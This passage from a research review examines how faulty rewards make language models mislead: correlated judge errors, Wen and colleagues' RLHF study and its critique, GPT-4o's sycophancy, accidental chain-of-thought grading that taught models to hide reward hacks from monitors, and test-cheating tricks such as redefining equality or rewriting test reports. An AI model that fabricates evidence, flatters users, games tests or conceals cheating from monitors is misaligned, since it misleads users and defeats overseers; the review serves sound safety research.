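With two outside checks, it is possible in principle to remove this noise. Call their errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Measured against the first check, the panel's error appears to be $\bar{e} - \eta_1$, and against the second, $\bar{e} - \eta_2$. If all the errors average zero and neither check's errors are related to the other's or to the panel's, multiplying the two measurements and averaging over many answers gives

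$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{e} - \eta_1)(\bar{e} - \eta_2)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{e})$$

because every term containing $\eta_1$ or $\eta_2$ averages to zero. The difficulty is finding two checks that are independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families as possible checks. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which means that on open-ended prompts they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. Such judges could hardly settle whether a panel shares an error.

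Eighty measured pairs of answers were too few to give a useful guarantee about how far the selected answer could fall short, even when one of the checks was a true answer key for mathematics. Afrin and Shihab estimate that such a guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs.

Preventing an exploit may take much less outside information than certifying that there is none. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable in long runs. When they did so on 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor what the judge treats as correct.

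Another possible reason is that a few checks could have a big effect if the penalty for being caught is severe. Only the judge saw the answer key, so the policy could not tell which prompts had one and behave well only on those. The reward also uses a logarithm, which heavily penalizes an exploit that the judge catches. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose an exploit raises the judge's probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% when the judge has no key, but lowers it to 0.1% when it does. The exploit gains about 0.1 on an unchecked prompt and loses about 6.8 on a checked one. If 1% of prompts are checked, the expected loss cancels nearly three quarters of the expected gain. If 10% are checked, the loss is about eight times the gain.

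The method needs questions with known answers that the policy can't tell apart from the rest. That is easy in school mathematics, but probably much harder for medical advice or a policy's reports about its own mistakes.

### Whether different developers' models make the same mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that models from different companies don't make independent errors, so simply buying judgments from several of them doesn't work very well as a way to build a good panel.

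In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are probably mistaken. It is more worrying that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

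Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another without an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. A policy that shares a misconception with its judge would be overrated in the same way.

The other study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Among 130 models, the overlap between models from different developers grew with capability. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.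 Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a voting panel. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the majority answer from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel got 72.0% of the items right, and its best member got 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

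Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for two models from the same company. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The judges also found contradictions too often, so they may have shared a broader idea of contradiction than the annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.44, on a benchmark of paired answers with fixed labels. There the panel got 92.7% right and the best single judge 95.5%. Kohli's panel is older than the best models of late 2026, which may differ. But if the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found has continued,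 the newer models' errors will have become more alike.

### Where the experimenter puts the error

Neither CHERRL nor the fruit experiment used a panel, but the effect of one is easy to calculate. Suppose five judges agree about everything except a planted bonus of 0.5, the size used in CHERRL. The table shows the bonus that remains after their scores are combined. The last column shows how often the rewarded feature would appear at the theoretical optimum if the scores were averaged, starting from a rate of 10% and with β = 5 in the notation of Shapira and colleagues.

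| Judges with the bonus | Average score | Median score | Lowest score | Feature rate after training on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 15.5% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.5% |

If the experimenters plant the bonus in one of five judges, averaging the scores removes four fifths of it, and taking the median or the lowest score removes it completely. If they plant it in all five, no way of combining the scores helps. How well ensembles appear to work therefore depends on how many judges the experimenters chose to bias before training began.

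This choice matters even more for a planted factual error. A judge without CHERRL's bonus neither rewards nor penalizes the feature, whereas a judge without the fruit error actively rewards true answers. Suppose the fruit judge gives false answers about fruit a score of 1 and true ones 0, while a correct judge does the opposite. With one fruit judge and four correct ones, false answers average 0.2 and true ones 0.8, so training would push the policy toward the truth. But if all five judges had learned from the same flipped labels, false answers would still average 1 and true ones 0. Raters' mistakes reach reward models in much the same way, since every model trained on a set of comparisons learns from the same wrong labels.

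The result would be more informative if the experimenter planted the error in varying numbers of judges, or gave each judge a partly shared error with a correlation similar to those measured in real panels, around 0.4 by Kohli's figures. Even this might make the ensemble look too effective, because Kohli measured errors on a fixed set of items that nobody had selected for fooling the judges. In training, an exploit that fools one of five averaged judges raises the reward a fifth as much as one that fools all five, so the policy learns the shared exploits faster if it produces both kinds equally often. As training continues, its answers may increasingly exploit the errors that averaging can't remove.

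## Experiments with human raters and a disputed result

The invented rules that fooled an AI judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment would not have fooled a person who wanted an essay. Researchers can only find out whether preference training teaches a policy to fool people by showing people its answers from before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. Other researchers have treated their result as evidence about ordinary training, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on reward and behavior, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". A later reexamination of the code casts doubt on that description.

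### Intended and unintended misleading

Wen and colleagues call misleading behavior *intended* if the experimenters steered the model toward it through the reward, the training data or the prompt, and *unintended* if all three were innocuous. The distinction is about the experimenters' aims, so a model could lie on purpose in an unintended case. Their examples of intended behavior come from a model that other researchers fine-tuned to write vulnerable code when a trigger appears, and from one trained on rewards designed to encourage flattery. By the same standard, the behavior in the fruit experiment and CHERRL is intended. Wen and colleagues object that such studies assume, without checking, that their conclusions hold for behavior nobody tried to produce.

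They also require that the behavior mislead people. A program that circles endlessly in a boat race to hit the same target exploits its reward in a way nobody intended, but anyone watching can see what it is doing.

To separate these cases, they define three rewards:

- $R^*$ is true correctness.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score used in training.

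If training raises $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ but not $R^*$, the policy has become more convincing without becoming more correct. Neither the fruit experiment nor CHERRL measured $R^{\text{human}}$ for its trained policies. This test is demanding because the policy trains only against the proxy, so it can fool people only if something it learns from the proxy also works on them.

### Two tasks and three judges

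For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of stories roughly 5,000 tokens long. The policy, based on Llama-2-7B, had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. They trained it against two reward models in separate runs. The *task-specific* one learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments in an earlier experiment. The *general* one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

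For programming, the experimenters used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed every test. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people evaluated programs and found that people wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore set the training reward to 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But as a judge, it accepts any program that passes those two tests, even if it fails others. The experimenters built in this error and knew exactly what it was, so it is a planted bias, although it imitates a natural one.

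The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and ten students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and access to the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which policy had written an answer. Each task used 250 questions.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
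|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward model. The last column of the table covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 in each setting. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out any wrong answers that training fixed.

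With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The table's approval and error rates show which mistakes increased, because approving more wrong answers raises both rates, while rejecting more right answers raises the error rate and lowers approval. If correctness stayed constant, evaluators approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. So part of the effect was that arguments became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In programming, nearly all the additional mistakes were approvals of wrong programs.

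Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three settings, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. The evaluators also spent no less time on the trained policy's answers. In the most informative control, the researchers trained with $R^*$ instead of the proxy. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than with the proxy. This is good evidence that the proxy's errors, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the answers misleading.

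The trained policy used fairly ordinary tricks. It supported wrong choices with invented statistics or selective quotations, and it argued more consistently than the starting policy, which also invented evidence but often nonsensically. In one programming example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

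### What the policy and the reward model were missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to extend this work to AI feedback. They posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* in December 2025, and the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, published a later version. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and Carroll also worked on the experiments with gameable users. But they dispute whether this experiment is evidence of how often standard training leads models to act on that incentive.

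When they reran the question-answering code, accuracy again fell slightly while the proxy reward rose. But each trained policy favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The checkpoint that the original authors released from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time. A policy that ignores the question this way will get about half the answers right if A and B are correct equally often.

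The cause was in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. During reinforcement learning, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's response. The task-specific one had also been trained without the stories. Neither reward model could therefore tell a real quotation from an invented one.

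Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. To fit it in, they replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also told the policy to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The proxy reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

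### What the ablation leaves open

Since several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran an *ablation*, an experiment that undoes some of the changes to see how much they mattered. They restored the shortened stories and the reward model without a story, but kept the new base model and prompts. Accuracy was close to chance, so the missing text accounts for most of the difference, but the reward hacking did not return.

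That conflicts with their summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing information. If missing information were enough to cause the hacking, reintroducing that flaw should have brought the hacking back. The new model or the new prompts must have helped prevent it, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it disappears with a different model or a modest change in prompts. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than identifying what caused the hacking.

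The new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. This change might matter a lot because inventing evidence was one of the original policy's main tricks. Flagging false quotations could discourage this even when the reward model isn't given the story, but the ablation doesn't isolate the checker's effect.

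The definition of hacking also matters. In the ablation, Chandna and colleagues counted a run as hacking only if the proxy rose and accuracy *fell*, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. If the proxy rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near 50%, the run would fit that weaker pattern.

Chandna and colleagues did no new human study, which is the biggest gap in their work. The improved policy was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows how convincing people would find those answers. Suppose training had raised approval of wrong answers from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. People would then wrongly approve about 20 answers per 100 instead of 24. A developer could therefore reduce the number of wrong answers people approve while making each remaining wrong answer more likely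 to mislead them.

The rerun also covered only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues reasonably expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, because it was never given the stories, but they did not retrain with it. In programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They had no corrected run to show how much this mattered, but in the December 2025 version they say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore better supported, even though its training reward was planted.

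### The original authors' reply

The December version includes a reply from the original authors, who stand by their main claim. They describe the study as a *model organism*, a model that researchers create to study a problem under controlled conditions, and say that flaws in the reward were part of the design. They did not prompt the policy to deceive people, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. In their view, a reward that a policy can exploit doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, and intentionality is a matter of degree.

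They also defend the setup as realistic because popular training software often truncates inputs and many companies cannot afford reinforcement learning on long texts. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. There appears to be no later reply, and the conference version of the critique omits this one.

The defense works better for the reward model than for the policy. A 5,000-token story takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had three minutes, so a judge that can check very little is a reasonable model of a hurried person. But those evaluators could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not. The earlier experiment that supplied the human verdicts had also given its judges help, including a tool that verified quotations. Cutting the policy's copy of the story removes the policy's best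 way of being right, which doesn't represent a weakness in human supervision.

Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly unfair, because a table in its appendix lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model and does not include the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The main text describes a standard pipeline with widely accepted rewards, and *The Policy Cliff* interprets it that way.

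### Missing information as a planted bias

A judge that lacks the story has no built-in preference for falsehood, unlike the fruit judge. It is simply unable to reward truth. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $s$ be how convincing the argument sounds, and let $w$ be how much the judge's score depends on correctness:

$$r = w\,c + s$$

Without the story, $w$ is close to zero. If right and wrong answers can be defended equally well, they earn the same average reward, and the reweighting theory predicts that training will make arguments more convincing without changing accuracy. Wen and colleagues observed roughly this in question answering.

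Giving the judge the story makes $w$ positive. With β = 5 in Shapira and colleagues' notation and $w$ = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. That would raise accuracy from 49% to 72%, the same change that Chandna and colleagues measured. The optimization pressure in their experiment is unknown, so the match is only an illustration, but it suggests that even a weak preference for correct answers can outweigh the appeal of bluffing. The policy's own access to the story also matters, because the policy must be able to find the correct answer.

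Missing information can thus have the same effect as a planted bias, even in a pipeline meant to be natural. Whether the experimenters wanted deception is a poor guide to whether their result will transfer to production. Judging that requires comparing what the judge could check and what information the policy had access to with the same conditions in production. Some production judges presumably do lack information, for instance when they grade an answer about a document too long for them to process. Before training, a developer can test for this by giving the judge matched right and wrong answers with equally polished arguments. If the judge scores them the same, training on its scores can only change the policy's style.

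The missing text also affects whether the policy was lying. If the policy could not have known the answer to most of the questions, it usually had no belief to contradict, so choosing B and defending it confidently is closer to bluffing than to concealing the truth. Inventing a quotation is still misleading, and the policy could have checked it against the part of the story it received.

### A lie detector that did not transfer

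Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector that works on a planted case would work on their programming policy. Earlier researchers had used a probe, which reads a model's internal activations, on a *sleeper agent*. This model had been fine-tuned to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning it gave a flawed program a higher suspicion score than a sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

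The probe had needed very little training data. It used the difference between the model's activations when the model answered yes and when it answered no to a question about being a helpful AI. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the probe with a small neural network and a search over many settings, and reported the best score they found. The probe still did no better than chance on their own policy's programs.

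They conclude that detectors validated on intended cases may not work on unintended ones. A probe may learn something specific to the planted case. The trigger switches the sleeper agent between two modes, so the agent's activations must differ between them, and a probe could detect that switch without detecting deception.

Alternatively, the programming policy may have had no hidden knowledge to detect. Its training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests and gave no signal about harder ones, so it might have written wrong programs in the same way as right ones, without representing which would fail. In that case, a detector of hidden knowledge should find nothing, and its score would reflect the absence of lying rather than a failure to detect it.

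One could distinguish between these explanations by training a probe on the policy's own programs, labeled right or wrong. If it worked, the policy's activations would contain relevant information that the original probe had missed, although the new probe might only be recognizing difficult problems. If it failed, the second explanation would become more likely. Wen and colleagues don't specify what data they trained their small network on, so their own search doesn't show which explanation is correct.

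Later results on transfer are mixed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* finds that a detector trained on one dataset and used on another can produce too many false alarms to be practical. But it also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes, trained on simple factual falsehoods, did generalize to strategic deception such as concealing insider trading. So transfer from artificial cases is possible, at least when the model appears to have the information it is concealing.

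*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten datasets covering different kinds of deception, mainly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. It concludes that the probes respond more to intent than to the content of a statement. If so, a probe should miss a policy that misleads people unintentionally, even though that policy could do just as much harm as a deliberately deceptive one to a user who relies on its program. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception in a model's activations can be separate from being able to control it, so a successful probe doesn't necessarily provide a remedy.

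The second explanation seems more natural for a policy that was never rewarded for knowing whether its programs worked, but the evidence doesn't exclude the first. A developer can't rely on the 99.3% figure in either case, because the detector will miss production lies if transfer fails and misleading answers if the policy isn't lying.

### Newer studies with people

Nobody appears to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human evaluation with full information and a current model. The closest large study measured persuasion instead of approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it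 to select the best of at least 12 possible replies at every turn.

For two open Llama models, this selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The models also made about one more factual claim per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues think dense information persuades people, which would explain why the selection favored it. Participants could hardly check every claim during a nine-minute chat. Real people supplied the signal and took part in the test, and random assignment gives good evidence that the selection caused these changes. The experimenters had told the models to persuade but hadn't rewarded inaccuracy.

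The effect is much smaller than the 24-point rise in false positives, though the two numbers measure different things. It was smaller still in models that their developers had already post-trained, where selection raised persuasion by 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies varied less, so the reward model had less to choose from. The covariance formula for best-of-N also predicts a smaller effect when replies vary less. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model might have a larger effect.

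*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) tested a misaligned model on human participants and found that training it to imitate persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, while further preference training added nothing (−0.01). In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, by contrast, the reward model produced a significant gain and imitation did not. The 2026 study was not preregistered, and its result might be specific to its data and training method, but it is a counterexample to the idea that preference training always makes a model more persuasive.

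Reinforcement learning that rewards belief change can have a larger effect on falsehood, at least against simulated people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models to persuade simulated receivers with assigned profiles. When the receiver was stubborn, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six over 100 training steps. Much like a planted bias, a stubborn profile provides a strong and consistent reward, in this case for pushing harder, whereas a real person might leave.

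Counting false claims can also miss other ways that answers mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, but also increased vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. *RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem to the timing of feedback in advice settings, where people rate a conversation before they experience its consequences. It proposes simulating those consequences before asking for the rating. Giving raters more time to read the answer wouldn't help, because the information they need doesn't exist yet.

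## What developers have reported from production training

OpenAI ran into this problem of early ratings in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Accounts like OpenAI's are the most direct evidence of what production training does, though developers could rarely run experimental comparisons. The accounts also describe different behaviors, including flattery, a verbal habit and concealment, all of which can come from a faulty reward without any lying.

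### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which skewed the model toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

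Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but testing changes one at a time may not reveal what they do together. As an invented example, suppose that flattering answers earn 0.2 less reward than frank ones, and that each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.1. With β = 5 in the notation of Shapira and colleagues, and flattery in 10% of the starting policy's answers, training under the old rewards would reduce it to about 4%. With any one of the changes, the figure would be about 6%, an increase that a test could easily miss. With all three, flattery would earn more than frankness and rise to 15.5% of answers.

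Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behavior. The small share of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, a comparison of versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions despite the testers' doubts and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

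The A/B test was a poor check on this reward. OpenAI's tests of this kind measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. If users overrate flattery, a reward built from their ratings will overrate it too, and so will a test based on more user ratings. Liu and colleagues' AI judge and its reference shared the same weakness.

The evidence about what made ChatGPT sycophantic is limited. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". The company removed the whole update at once, so the rollback can't show which change was responsible. A second training run that left out only the thumbs reward would have helped isolate that reward's effect, but OpenAI reports no such run. The common belief that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy is plausible, but the company's evidence doesn't establish it.

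Readers of Williams and colleagues' experiments, published the year before, could have predicted the direction of the change, because the policies in those experiments learned from simulated users' ratings to endorse bad decisions. They could not have predicted how widespread it would be, because the 2% result concerned a policy that singled out receptive users, and OpenAI doesn't break down the flattery by type of user. CHERRL would not have shown the failure as OpenAI describes it, because its ordinary judge kept the same weight throughout and nothing restraining the policy weakened.

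Neither account includes a test of what GPT-4o took to be true, so they don't establish whether it was being deceptive, although OpenAI's word "disingenuous" implies that it didn't mean its praise. Some of the behavior that OpenAI lists, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, can do harm without any false statement. Telling someone that a hopeless business plan is brilliant would be a falsehood, but to call it a lie, one would want to know whether the same model judged the plan hopeless when a neutral party asked.

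### Creature words and reused outputs

OpenAI's second case is much less serious but better documented. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

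ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without it. That alone doesn't show that the reward caused the mentions, because the Nerdy setting also instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness.

OpenAI looked for a cause in training by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This is fairly good evidence of a reward error, but it is weaker than evidence from paired answers that differ only in the word, because the answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The 76.2% is also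 a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to responses without them, where creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training. Li and colleagues saw a similar spillover in their tiny network, which used shared parameters for different problems.

This looks like the opposite of what happened with Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which encouraged bad decisions in 2% of users and advised the rest properly. The difference may be that the other users rated bad advice poorly, whereas rewards outside the Nerdy setting perhaps did little to discourage mentions of goblins. The fruit experiment fits this explanation, since falsehoods stayed more closely confined to fruit when the training data included other subjects, on which false answers lost reward. A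 falsehood that a judge rewards in one setting should therefore spread less than a harmless word, if the judges in other settings can recognize it as false.

OpenAI describes a second route, which runs from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. If the reward makes mentions of goblins more common in those outputs, a model that learns to imitate them will mention goblins more readily, and its own outputs may become examples in turn. OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy setting, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

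The reweighting formula suggests why reuse matters so much. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of answers and each round of reinforcement learning triples its odds. If every new model starts from 0.1%, each will end at 0.3%. If each one starts where the last ended, the rate will go from 0.3% to 0.9% and then 2.6%. Correcting the reward at that point would stop the growth but leave the next model starting from 2.6%. (Again, the numbers are only for illustration.)

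To address both routes, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the words, and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding product. The company doesn't report a run that removed only the reward or only the reused examples, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

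One could have predicted much of this from two planted-bias experiments. In CHERRL, the policy learned to use rewarded words on both tasks, and Hahm and colleagues showed that a reward model could come to favor an irrelevant word that no rater cared about. Neither experiment followed a habit from one released model to its successor. CHERRL's onsets are counted in steps of a single run, so they can't help date a habit that built up over several generations of models.

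Goblin metaphors do not deceive anyone, but a false claim could pass from model to model in the same way, even after the developer had corrected the judge that first rewarded it. The false claim would be much harder to filter out, because someone would first have to know that it was false. For the goblins, OpenAI could search for a list of words, and even then most of the mentions of frogs it found were legitimate.

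### Shortcuts hidden from written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. Monitoring becomes less useful if training rewards reasoning that looks good. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

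Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

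These figures measure different things. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent, 89 mentioned) there were 126 at the end (46 silent, 80 mentioned). Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% drop must therefore be largely due to the model using fewer telltale words about hacks it still mentioned. A developer who searched the reasoning for those words would have believed that cheating had fallen sharply when it had increased.

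Google has better evidence about the cause than OpenAI had for GPT-4o. After Google removed the reasoning from the reward's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. A single comparison run can't rule out other differences between the runs, but it makes the accidental penalty a much more likely cause than training in general.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes the planted experiment that predicts this result. Researchers deliberately included a monitor of the model's reasoning in the reward, and the model learned to hide its intentions while still cheating. Neither the fruit experiment nor CHERRL would have revealed this behavior, because their judges scored only answers.

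Leaving something out of written reasoning can mislead a monitor without any false statement. The change also doesn't show that the model wanted to mislead anyone, since a penalty on certain words could make them rarer, much as a reward made goblins more common. The result still matters for the study of lying because written reasoning is one of the few sources of evidence about what a model was trying to do, and this kind of training makes it less reliable.

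OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes in larger runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning of several models the company later released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

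OpenAI found no sign of serious damage. Letting graders see the reasoning changed their judgments about as often as slightly changing the instructions did for graders that couldn't see it. A score for how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

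Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large effect, and says it removes about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. A small effect limited to a few important attempts is harder to exclude. If the model revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only for those, they would make up 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop revealing the goal without visibly changing the average agreement between graders or the monitoring score. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed this or other concerning material.

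Reused outputs could also pass concealment on to new models. Redwood Research warns in an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, that a new model could partly inherit obscured reasoning if its developer uses an older model's reasoning to start its training. A developer could not find an omission by searching for a particular word, as it could with the goblins.

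### Production tasks with added knowledge

In an Anthropic study of November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a language model on coding tasks from the company's production training. Once the model had learned to cheat on these tasks, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests. This was a deliberate experiment rather than an ordinary production run, because the researchers had first given the model knowledge of the cheats.

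Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because Anthropic hasn't released the tasks, the full training method or Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and described it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

| Part of the experiment | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
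|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | From production training | Public programming problems with added weaknesses |
| Model | Claude | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, at two sizes each |
| Knowledge of the cheats | Added through invented documents or the prompt | Added in the same two ways |
| Tests for wider misbehavior | Six, including questions from earlier work by Betley and colleagues | The same six, with revised grading |

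The program could cheat by redefining equality so that every comparison came out true, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or changing the test report to "passed". In the version without invented documents, the prompt described these cheats and told the model not to use them.

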